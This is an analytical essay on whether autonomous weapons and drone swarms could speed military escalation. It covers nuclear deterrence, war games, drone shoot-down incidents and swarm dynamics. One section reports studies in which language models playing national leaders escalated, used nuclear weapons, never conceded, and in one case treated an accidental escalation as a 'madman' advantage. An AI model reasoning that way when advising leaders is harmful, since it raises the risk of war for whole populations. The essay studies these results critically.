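Nuclear deterrence relies on a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and could destroy the attacker in return. Countries protect these weapons by hiding submarines at sea and driving missile launchers around on land. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how drone swarms might be used against such forces to find mobile launchers, help missiles reach their targets, disable air and missile defences ahead of a larger attack, and hunt submarines. Altmann and Sauer add that small drones could attack the antennas, sensors and air intakes on which nuclear forces depend.

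Horowitz and colleagues doubt that swarms could do the hardest of these jobs. To sink a missile submarine, a navy must detect something, recognise it as the right kind of submarine, track it for hours or even days, bring a weapon within range, and hit it. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and they can exchange data only slowly and over short distances. Johnson accepts that experts disagree about this, but replies that drones need not watch the whole ocean. He cites John Gower, a retired British admiral, who suggests that a fairly even spread of sensors might make it workable to search the open sea. Horowitz and colleagues also cite Gower, but as evidence that even the narrow waters British submarines must pass through would probably need a great many sensors.

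An attacker also has to find nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons, because no rational government would start a nuclear war with a substantial risk that some would survive to be fired back. If a navy has an independent 90 per cent chance of sinking each of four submarines, its chance of sinking all four is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, which leaves a one-in-three chance that at least one survives to fire. Against 100 mobile launchers, even a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives.

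Johnson's main argument is that the mere belief that the swarm might succeed is enough to create distrust and tempt the weaker side to use its weapons before it loses them. His example is China, which has few missile submarines. Even if American underwater drones were programmed to threaten only China's ordinary attack submarines, Chinese commanders might fear for the ones that carry nuclear missiles. The executive summary of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) likewise warns that a state might adopt untested technology or change its nuclear doctrine merely because it believes a rival's AI could defeat its retaliatory force.

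Such fear is plausible, but it need not lead to an early launch. A worried government can instead build more submarines, use decoys, or keep hostile drones away from its ports. It can do little of this in a crisis that lasts only days, so the danger is greatest for a country that already doubts its own forces when the crisis begins.

Hitting a nuclear system by mistake would be much easier than hunting down a whole arsenal. Some countries use the same radars or communications for conventional and nuclear operations, and Horowitz and colleagues worry that an autonomous weapon might strike one of these shared systems by accident. For example, a Harpy drone could home in on an air-defence radar that also watches for nuclear missiles. The drone would be working as designed, but the enemy might take the strike as an attempt to blind it before a nuclear attack. The doubts about tracking submarines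 don't apply here, because one drone and one radar would be enough. This seems the most credible path from a clash between conventional machines to a nuclear crisis.

For a clash between machines to widen into a war, somebody would still have to respond. Johnson, one of the more pessimistic writers on the subject, takes it as given for now that "human decisions escalate a situation". He expects machines to bring leaders to those decisions sooner.

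### Would armed forces accept the risk?

Horowitz objects more broadly that many of these scenarios require armed forces to act against their own interests. "Most important, militaries want their systems to work," he writes, and a weapon that attacks the wrong target does not work. Commanders also want control over their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction, and leaders dislike losing options when a conflict might escalate. Better software might give them more time to think by detecting a launch or a false alarm sooner.

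Johnson, like Altmann and Sauer, thinks competition could outweigh this caution. They quote Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, but might have to reconsider if a rival did. The Pentagon now holds that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, which suggests that Johnson, Altmann and Sauer were right to worry about conventional weapons.

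The incentives support Horowitz's argument more strongly for nuclear weapons. He makes an exception for countries that lack confidence in their second-strike force, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which he considers more likely to be tempted by automation. He also thinks the risk is greatest early in a technology's life, when people tend to overrate it. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence to settle the matter, since armed forces have barely begun to bring modern AI into nuclear operations.

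### Where machine speed sets the pace

Automating a decision saves only the time that people would have spent on it. The weapon still has to reach its target. Suppose a person takes one minute to approve a reply, a machine takes almost no time, and each side replies only after the enemy's weapon has arrived. With rounded, invented figures, the saving varies enormously:

| Setting | Travel time | Reply with human approval | Reply without it | Times faster |
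|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed robots 400 metres apart | 0.5 seconds | 60.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 121 |
| Warships 30 km apart, fast missiles | 30 seconds | 90 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 |
| Slow drones flying 200 km | 60 minutes | 61 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.02 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 30 minutes | 31 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.03 |

A president would want more than a minute to decide, but even if he took ten, removing him from the decision would make the missile exchange only a third faster. A country also gains little by replying before the missiles land if enough of its own force will survive them. A government that doubts that enough would survive may want to launch on warning, and the minutes then matter a great deal.

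A literal flash war is therefore possible mainly at short range. *Are Killer Robots the Future of War?* (Atherton, 2018) describes an imaginary patrol on the border between Estonia and Russia, with an armed robot on each side. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle. In less than a second, both robots have turned their guns on people. No officer has time to intervene, and neither side has to travel to reach the other.

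A clash could also widen in crowded seas and airspace. Johnson expects close encounters in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea to become more prone to accidents if China adds autonomy to its missiles. Ships and aircraft there may be within seconds of each other's weapons, and each side can see only some of the other's forces. Air defence is also a risk because a battery may have only seconds to fire, however far the missile has travelled, although a mistaken shot would not be aimed at the enemy's territory.

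In these places machines could turn one mistake into a battle before anyone understood what was happening. The battle would usually take minutes or hours to spread to distant bases, and the governments could talk during that time. They could lose that chance by authorising distant forces in advance to join in automatically, and a nervous government might do so because it expects a flash war.

### Leaving something to chance

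If unpredictable weapons can start wars, a government may try to exploit that danger. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how this could work. He was addressing the problem that a threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's ideas, gives the example of West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. The Western allies could not have freed the city without attacking far larger armies, and starting a nuclear war over it would have been ruinous.

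A leader who would never order a nuclear war can still threaten one by doing something that might cause it, such as sending troops or ships where a clash could get out of hand. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Defence in Depth's *AI Arms and Influence* (2019) repeats his image of two people roped together on a cliff. One can frighten the other by dancing near the edge, because he might slip.

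Suppose countries A and B both claim an island worth 5 to A and 10 to B, and either would lose 1,000 in a war. A should accept a chance of war of up to 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent, and B of up to 1 per cent. If B's patrols create a risk of 0.7 per cent, A does better to give up the island, while B is still willing to stay. Once A withdraws, B calls its ships home and the risk disappears. The country that values the island more gets it, probably without a shot being fired. This is the best case for unpredictable weapons, because the threat works even though B never intends to fight.

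The bargain depends on B being able to set the risk at about 0.7 per cent. If B sends a swarm whose interactions with A's drones nobody can forecast, B's engineers might estimate the risk at 0.7 per cent and A's analysts at 0.2 per cent when the true figure is 3 per cent. A would then see no reason to leave, even though the true risk is three times the most B would accept for the island and six times the most A would accept. The danger puts no pressure on either government because neither knows how large it is.

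B must also be able to remove the danger once A gives way, or A gains nothing by doing so. Leys imagines American submersibles that have orders to sink Chinese warships and have lost contact with their commanders. Two weeks into the war the two sides agree to a ceasefire, but one of the submersibles then sinks a Chinese cruiser. The Americans have to admit they can't stop the others, and China breaks off the talks. Leys connects this to another of Schelling's points, that a threat works only if the enemy believes it will end when he complies.

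Automation can also strengthen a threat by making the response certain. According to War on the Rocks, a leader who hands nuclear launch authority to a computer gives up the option of backing down, which makes his threat easier to believe but adds the risk of a malfunction. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) examines threats of this kind. Such threats depend on predictability, because the enemy has to know exactly what will set the system off. An erratic machine would serve this purpose poorly, and a large military exercise might trigger it.

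Governments may not need machines to make Schelling's threat. Pauly and his co-author Rose McDermott argue that leaders can create a risk of catastrophe without giving up control over their nuclear weapons, because human emotion already brings chance into a crisis. If they are right, an uncontrollable swarm adds much danger but very little bargaining power. Schelling's threat works best with weapons that leaders can send in small numbers, keep at a chosen distance and call back, while enemies remain unsure what will happen if they stay.

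Historians still disagree about whether leaders lose control of events in this way. A roundtable by RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, notes that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. If such wars almost never happen, as sceptics think, then warnings about a flash war are weaker, but so is the case for using unpredictable weapons to frighten a rival.

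## What do war games and real drone incidents show about escalation?

Governments can't rerun a real crisis with slower weapons to see whether it would have ended sooner, so researchers use war games, in which people or programs respond to an invented crisis. RAND, an American research organisation, ran one about autonomous weapons and described it in an exploratory report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players gave their systems different degrees of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment, and the speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

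These two findings may be connected. A government that gives its machines more freedom to look determined also has less time to correct them, so sending that signal raises the risk. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

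One game can show that machine speed might widen a conflict, but not how often it would. The same players might have escalated with slower weapons too, and only a matching game with slower weapons could rule that out. Organisers also have to decide how future weapons behave, so their own expectations affect the result. Some later games did include a comparison. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes in *Algorithmic Stability* the randomised crisis games it held in early 2023 for players with at least ten years' experience in national security. But those games varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI, not how fast the weapons acted.

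### Losing a drone and losing a crew

The best-controlled evidence from human players is about a different question: how people respond after an aircraft is shot down. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, recruited 28 people with military experience, randomly divided them into seven teams, and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response. In the scenario, the invented country of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

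All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams were already more aggressive and the type of aircraft made no difference, random assignment would have put those three in the crewed games only one time in 35. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is.

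The players' conversations help explain it. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, and one team proposed fighter escorts for later flights and threatened to use force next time. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could bring a harsher response.

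In the games, the crew of the crewed aircraft died, so the effect of their deaths was mixed with the effect of losing a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. They favoured stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of an uncrewed one, even when they read that the pilot had been rescued or captured. However, all the participants were American, and the games had no opposing team and no elected leaders, who might care more about public anger.

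Milder retaliation doesn't necessarily mean fewer wars. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expected little retaliation. If governments shot at drones three times as often as at crewed aircraft, but the victims were a third as likely to strike back, drones and crewed aircraft would lead to the same number of retaliatory strikes.

### Iran, Turkey and the Black Sea

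Real incidents mostly fit the war games' results. On 20 June 2019, during high tension between Iran and the United States, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. President Donald Trump gave a similar explanation: "We had nobody in the drone." The United States responded with a cyberattack, and Trump said he had called off air strikes because they would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The two countries therefore came closer to fighting than the outcome suggests.

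On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, according to the US military, and the drone's operators brought it down in the water. Russia denied that the two aircraft had made contact. The United States protested and released video of the encounter, but did not retaliate with force.

Two incidents between Turkey and Russia in 2015 are the closest thing to a natural comparison between losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. However, Russia may have retaliated partly because the jet was Turkey's second attack.

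Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, meaning that they give governments ways to hurt each other without killing anyone. But in *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, the American research organisation CNA argues that such options may tempt governments to escalate on purpose, and that rivals do not yet agree on what counts as a serious attack on a drone. When China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, it called the vehicle a hazard to navigation, while the United States called the seizure unlawful.

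None of these incidents involved two automated forces firing at each other. Each involved a single drone that did not fire back, and leaders had hours or days after the encounter ended to decide how to respond. The incidents show that governments can show restraint after losing a machine, but not how many machines, ships and people would be lost in a fast clash before a government had that chance.

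War games have given some attention to collisions between drones. Breaking Defense reports that experts in a game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution considered encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles. They thought the United States should adopt new safety rules for its own vehicles even if China refused to do the same, or agreed and then broke its promise. This was the participants' judgement, and the game did not measure how many accidents such rules would prevent.

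### Language models as national leaders

The largest body of new evidence comes from war games without human players. Researchers describe a crisis to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, and ask it to act as a country's leader or adviser. These experiments test software that might influence decisions about war, but they do not test weapons.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started much of this work. The researchers simulated eight invented countries interacting for 14 turns, each representing a day. In each game, one language model played all eight countries, choosing on each turn from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten games for each combination, or 150 in total.

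Each action earned points according to its severity:

score = 2ˣ − 4, where x runs from 1 to 6

Calming a conflict therefore scored −2, ordinary diplomacy 0, military posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear attack 60. All five models escalated at first, and none reduced the conflict by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days. In the scenario that began without a conflict, the results were:

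| Model | Average escalation score | Nuclear actions per game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 0.4 |

GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons 17 times as often as GPT-3.5 but had a similar score, because one nuclear attack adds only as many points as fifteen acts of posturing. The score is useful for comparing games played by one model, but can be badly misleading when two models escalate in different ways. GPT-4-Base also lacked the training that companies use to make their products follow instructions and avoid harm, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how those products behave.

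These models are now old, and small changes to the set-up can greatly alter the results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the scenario without an initial conflict using Mistral-7B, a small model. Each version was run ten times. The average score was 6.37. It fell to 3.33 when they reduced the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, and to 2.76 when they told the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting. That instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks.

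Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, which comes from one small model. Their scoring also ignored whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that surrendered everything would have scored very well. With the instruction to consider de-escalation, the average score on the last day was still 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it.

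### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intended action and chose their actual one, without seeing the other's choice. Payne scored the 30 available options from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

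In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

Payne's games included accidents, which makes them more relevant to unpredictable weapons. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen. The player learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the result. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games, which reflects Payne's settings more than the models' behaviour. For example, if each of 20 actions has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent.

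GPT-5.2 treated one of its own accidents as a possible advantage. It wrote that the accident "provides a 'madman' window", because the opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. In two other cases, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action short of all-out nuclear war, and an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. A government in that position would have to persuade its enemy that the final step was unintended, even though the action it had chosen was only slightly less extreme.

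The rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game, so a player that made a concession would usually lose ground. But the rules don't fully explain the escalation. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear posturing. In scenarios with a deadline, the same model was far more aggressive, and the median of its most severe actions rose from 175 to 900, so a test without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was.

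In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the goals in such games matter more than the models. In their own game, two nuclear-armed countries had a border dispute, and the models could propose any move instead of choosing from a list. The countries avoided war, and they avoided it again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one country to settle the dispute on its own terms.

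League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether the difference from Payne's results comes from the goals or the free choice of moves. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, changing one factor at a time. They also warn against treating repeated games as independent evidence, since every copy of a model has the same biases. In a set of Napoleonic games they ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened, apparently because the model was repeating history rather than responding to the situation.

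### Hundreds of thousands of answers

A much larger test found less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. They changed the country in the leader's role and added sentences about the danger to produce 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on every model, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

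This differs from Payne's 95 per cent partly because he counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. The remaining gap could come from Payne's rules, the way each side reacted to the other, or the different models.

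Repeating a question often changed the answer. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models also chose a nuclear threat or attack more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (about 10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues point out that some of that difference may reflect real policies. Language can also affect the answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which only one country had nuclear weapons and could win by launching them. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

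Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, but an earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices.

These percentages do not apply to drones. The software that guides a drone to a target processes camera images or radar signals, often in a fraction of a second, rather than reading a description of a crisis and deciding whether to threaten nuclear war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied which targets language models chose in 90 simulated conflicts, which is a little closer to weapons use. All three models he tested attacked civilian objects, but he measured unlawful targeting and harm to civilians, not escalation between states.

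The language-model war games are most relevant to what happens after a clash between machines, when a leader asks for advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues, but a model could still influence the options a leader sees. A model that recommended restraint at one point and a nuclear threat hours later, on the same facts, would be a serious problem in a crisis.

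### Do people forgive a machine?

Leys argues that a malfunction gives both sides a way to avoid escalation, but this depends on the victims being willing to blame the software. Lin-Greenberg's games do not test that willingness, because they varied only whether the attack hit a drone or a crew, and the attacker was always a human enemy acting on purpose.

Survey experiments on autonomous weapons have mostly asked whether people support using them. *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that Americans' views depend significantly on whether they think such weapons make more mistakes than human-operated ones. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, in which information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected public support similarly in all four countries. *Is Morality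 a Convenience?*, a 2026 conference paper, instead examines how a sense of threat affects Americans' views on moral responsibility for civilian deaths in AI-enabled warfare.

These surveys suggest that people consider a machine's error rate when deciding whether to approve of it. They don't measure whether the citizens of a country that had just lost 30 sailors would accept a foreign government's claim of a software fault. People who expect machines to make mistakes might find the claim easier to believe, or they might be angrier that that government deployed the weapon at all.

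### Putting the evidence together

The experiments and incidents are fairly good evidence that governments respond less harshly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crew. The evidence that machine speed widens a clash before anyone can respond is much weaker, and among these war games it comes mainly from RAND's. A better test would have two opposing teams, with simulated weapons that exchange fire between the players' turns. The organisers would give some teams fast weapons and others slow ones, and vary whether anyone died in the scenario.

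The two effects work in opposite directions. With the invented odds for the disputed strait, automation doubled the chance of war during a crisis from 1 in 16 to 1 in 8. If a side that loses only drones is half as likely to strike back, the chance returns to 1 in 16. But if the clash also sinks the patrol boat and kills its 30 sailors, there is little reason to expect that restraint, and the chance stays at 1 in 8.

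## Why is a swarm's behaviour hard to foresee?

What drones do in the first few minutes of a clash partly determines how far it spreads. If they fly as a swarm, their owner may be unable to predict what they will do, because each drone adjusts to the others. This can be true even when the owner knows every line of their software and no enemy is present.

A drone in a swarm typically follows local rules based only on what it can sense or hear nearby, such as keeping ten metres from the closest drone, turning the way its neighbours turn, or going after the nearest target. No rule specifies the group's shape or where it will go. When one drone turns, its neighbours turn, then their neighbours do, and some of those turns affect the first drone in return. The resulting pattern is emergent, so the engineer who wrote the rules has to run or simulate the swarm to find out what they produce. Hälterlein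 (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, quotes the Defense Science Board's view that "predicting collective behaviours from the rules followed by individual entities is difficult".

### A swarm with one rule

In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, described perhaps the simplest model of this kind. Particles move across a flat surface, all at the same constant speed. At each time step, every particle takes the average heading of all the particles within a set distance, including itself, and adds a random error:

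new heading = average heading nearby + a random error between −η/2 and +η/2

Suppose a drone flies at 10° and its two neighbours fly at 20° and 60°. The average of the three headings is about 30°. If the random error is −12°, the drone flies at 18° until the next step. The quantity η, called the noise, could represent anything in a real swarm that makes a drone misjudge its neighbours or miss its heading, such as a poor compass, a gust of wind or a jammer that corrupts messages.

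To measure how well the group moves together, add up all the velocities as arrows and compare the length of the result with what it would be if everyone flew the same way:

order = length of the summed velocities ÷ (number of particles × speed)

Four drones flying north have an order of 1. If two of them turn east, the order falls to 0.71, and if those two turn south instead, it falls to 0.

Vicsek and colleagues started their particles at random positions with random headings. When the noise was low and the particles were close together, they all ended up moving in the same direction. The rule doesn't specify that direction, so someone who knew the rule perfectly could foresee that the particles would align but not which way they would head.

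Above a threshold of noise, the group never agreed. At one density the threshold was 2.9 radians, which means errors of up to 83° either way, so averaging can absorb a great deal of error. Just below the threshold, order followed a simple law:

order ∝ (threshold − noise)^0.45

Order falls faster as the noise approaches the threshold. Raising the noise from 80 to 89 per cent of the threshold cuts order by about a quarter, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent cuts order by about two-thirds. A little more noise then destroys it. An operator who had watched a swarm cope with increasingly heavy jamming would have little warning that the next small increase would scatter it.

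Horton and Holubec (2025), in *Order-Disorder Transition and Phase Separation in Delay Vicsek Model*, explain that the loss of order looks gradual in small groups but is sudden in large ones. They simulated up to 131,072 particles, and near the threshold where order breaks down, the group flipped back and forth between more and less orderly states while the settings stayed the same. No army has a swarm that large, and the size at which the loss becomes sudden depends on the particles' speed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a large swarm will fail as gradually as a small one.

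Horton and Holubec also made the particles react to old information, as drones do when messages arrive late. Without a delay, the group became fully disordered when the errors reached about 86° in either direction. With the longest delay for which they give a figure, this happened at 122°. But long delays also made full alignment break down more easily into dense bands moving through a disordered background. A jammer that slows a swarm's messages might therefore steady the swarm or break it up, depending on how large the errors already are.

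### Ten drones near Bordeaux

The particles in these models are points that can't collide and have nothing to attack. Vicsek's group later flew real quadcopters using a related rule, as Virágh, Vásárhelyi and colleagues reported in *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013). Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues looked for the threshold itself in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025). They flew ten small drones outdoors, each responding to the two neighbours that influenced it most, and varied how strongly each drone turned to match its neighbours. The wind and the radio link supplied noise, so they did not add any.

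When this alignment strength was low, the drones formed a loose cloud. When it was high, they flew together like a school of fish. Small disturbances had the largest effects in a narrow range of settings between the two. This range was about 0.1 to 0.2 outdoors but 0.05 to 0.075 in simulation, so a setting that kept the simulated drones in good order could put the real ones in this sensitive range.

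The number of drones also affected how orderly the swarm was. In simulation, a group of 20 needed about twice the alignment strength of a group of ten to fly in equally good order. An owner who added ten drones without changing the software could turn an orderly swarm into a loose one. *Bugs with Features* (2025) likewise found that larger simulated swarms took longer to align and ended up less orderly.

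The sensitive range has advantages, so engineers can't simply avoid it. Verdoucq and colleagues found that a swarm there reorganised readily and recovered quickly from disturbances, though they acknowledge that the same sensitivity makes it more vulnerable to measurement errors. An army that wants its swarm to respond quickly to an enemy therefore has a reason to operate it where its behaviour is hardest to foresee.

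### Rules, plans and learned teamwork

How much an owner can foresee depends on how the drones coordinate. If each drone follows written local rules, the owner can read what it will do in a given situation and run simulations to see what the group tends to do. In 2016 the Pentagon released 103 small Perdix drones, which it described as sharing "a distributed brain". A few appeared to crash, and the others rearranged themselves to cover the gaps. An observer might well have predicted that they would fill the gaps, but not which drone would fill which gap.

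A central planner makes individual actions much easier to foresee, because one program assigns every drone a route or a target and a commander can read the plan before launch. The actions become harder to foresee if the planner keeps revising the assignments in flight, because they then depend on what the enemy does. Swarm engineers also have reasons to avoid central planning. Hälterlein notes that it creates a single point of failure and is hard to extend to large groups. Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, compared a planner that had full information with robots that reacted only to what was in front of them. The simple robots did well until the space became fairly crowded, and they needed far less computing.

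The behaviour of drones that learned together is the hardest to foresee. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs practise as a team to improve their joint results. Wood, Robbins and colleagues warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that such systems may be "fully and fundamentally opaque to humans". Each program has adapted to the behaviour of the others, so an engineer who examines one drone's program learns little about the team.

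Robots that have learned to work as a team can still do so when communication is poor. In *EgoSwarm* (2026), robots that learned to cooperate partly from demonstrations by groups of people succeeded in 65 of 90 trials (72.2 per cent). When the researchers discarded 30 per cent of the messages between robots and delayed the rest by an extra tenth of a second, the robots succeeded in 60 of 90 (66.7 per cent). The difference could be due to chance, and is much smaller than the collapse in the Vicsek model. An owner of such robots could estimate fairly well how often they succeed, but could not tell from their weights which attempts would fail or what the robots would do when that happened.

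### What simulated battles revealed

If engineers can't predict the outcome from a swarm's rules, they can simulate the swarm many times and look for a formula that fits the results. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues did this for three kinds of mission in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), using millions of simulated runs.

In one mission, an attacking swarm flies towards a valuable target and a defending swarm comes out to meet it. In a sample battle, each side had 40 drones with identical weapons, and the attackers destroyed every defender and then the target. Their advantage came from a rule that made them steer around the defenders, who had no such rule and ended up chasing them from behind.

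Clark and colleagues then varied the numbers and the weapons. Whatever the combination, most attackers survived when there were few defenders and almost none did when there were many, with a fairly sharp change in between. They could locate that change by calculating an "effective" number of attackers:

effective attackers ≈ attackers × (attackers' rate of fire ÷ defenders' rate of fire)^0.6 × 5e^(−1.8 × defenders' range ÷ attackers' range)

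Against 50 attackers with a weapon range of 6 units, a defence needs about 83 drones with the same range and rate of fire. It needs about 99 if its drones fire twice as fast but have a range of only 4. Few planners would have guessed that the slower-firing drone with the longer range was the better choice, or by how much.

The formula fails when the defenders' range falls below a critical value. The effective number of attackers then rose by a factor of 10 to 100. The simulated weapons' power faded smoothly with distance, so the weapons themselves had no such cut-off. Clark and colleagues think the critical range probably comes from the distance at which the attackers start to steer away. If so, an enemy could make a well-planned defence useless by changing one number in its drones' software, and nobody could see the change by looking at the drones.

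In another mission, which tested communication, underwater vehicles searched an area while random accidents or attacks destroyed some of them. If neighbours could exchange data, the survivors took over the lost vehicles' share of the search and kept their findings. Without communication, covering a fifth of the area took about three times as many vehicles, and covering four-fifths took about ten times as many. A search that 21 communicating vehicles could almost complete would need more than 200 without communication. Because this ratio rises with the coverage required, a commander who lost communication could not correct a forecast by applying a fixed discount.

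In the remaining mission, drones pursued targets that had scattered. Doubling the number of pursuers made the group about 2.8 times as strong by the measure Clark and colleagues used, but in the battle between swarms, doubling the attackers only doubled their effective number. Experience with one task can therefore mislead a planner about another. Clark and colleagues do not claim that their formulas are universal and have not checked them against real drones. They also studied mostly averages, which can hide how badly a single run may go.

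### Drones that get in one another's way

A swarm's members share airspace and radio channels, so each new one helps with the task but also obstructs the others. *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (2023) distinguishes congestion in movement from congestion in communication, where conflicting or outdated information spreads through the group. Even without a traffic jam, avoiding other robots can interrupt the work. In the simulations in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025), robots stopped collecting data while they turned on the spot to avoid one another.

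A crowded swarm can work well in one run and fail in another, even when the settings are the same. In *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023) simulated a warehouse in which thousands of robots carry goods along rails, and ran each setting 96 times. At low traffic, throughput rose steadily as more robots entered. Once about 10,000 robots an hour were entering, some runs still performed almost perfectly, others seized up and delivered almost nothing, and very few fell in between. Two much smaller simulated swarms, one herding objects together and one moving towards a light, split in the same way.

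An average can hide how much a swarm's performance varies from run to run. If half the runs deliver 100 loads and half deliver none, the average is 50, although no run delivered 50. Kuckling and colleagues also warn that a swarm near its best size may work well for a while and then break down suddenly. Engineers who tune a swarm for the highest performance could bring it close to that size without knowing the risk. Even a sensible remedy, such as having some robots withdraw when it gets crowded, could cause a sudden jump in performance.

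Random movement scatters a swarm in the Vicsek model, but it can help robots that block one another's way. Liu and colleagues studied robots that head for individual goals and stop when another robot is in front of them. With no randomness in their steering, the robots stayed stuck in clusters. With enough randomness, the jams dissolved, and the robots reached the most goals when the randomness was just above the level needed for this. More randomness only lengthened the journeys. Experiments with physical robots showed similar behaviour. An engineer therefore has to know whether a swarm is closer to scattering or to jamming before predicting whether a disturbance will help or harm it.

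### What an enemy can do to a swarm

Disturbances to a swarm can be accidental, but an enemy can also choose which ones to cause, and can target the links between drones as well as the drones themselves.

In a mild example, Verdoucq and colleagues sent an extra drone straight at the centre of their swarm. When it came from the front, the group turned sharply and briefly lost its alignment. The group also split into an upper and a lower part, then re-formed about five seconds after the intruder left. The swarm recovered quickly, but the intruder only flew through, without carrying a weapon or imitating a member of the swarm.

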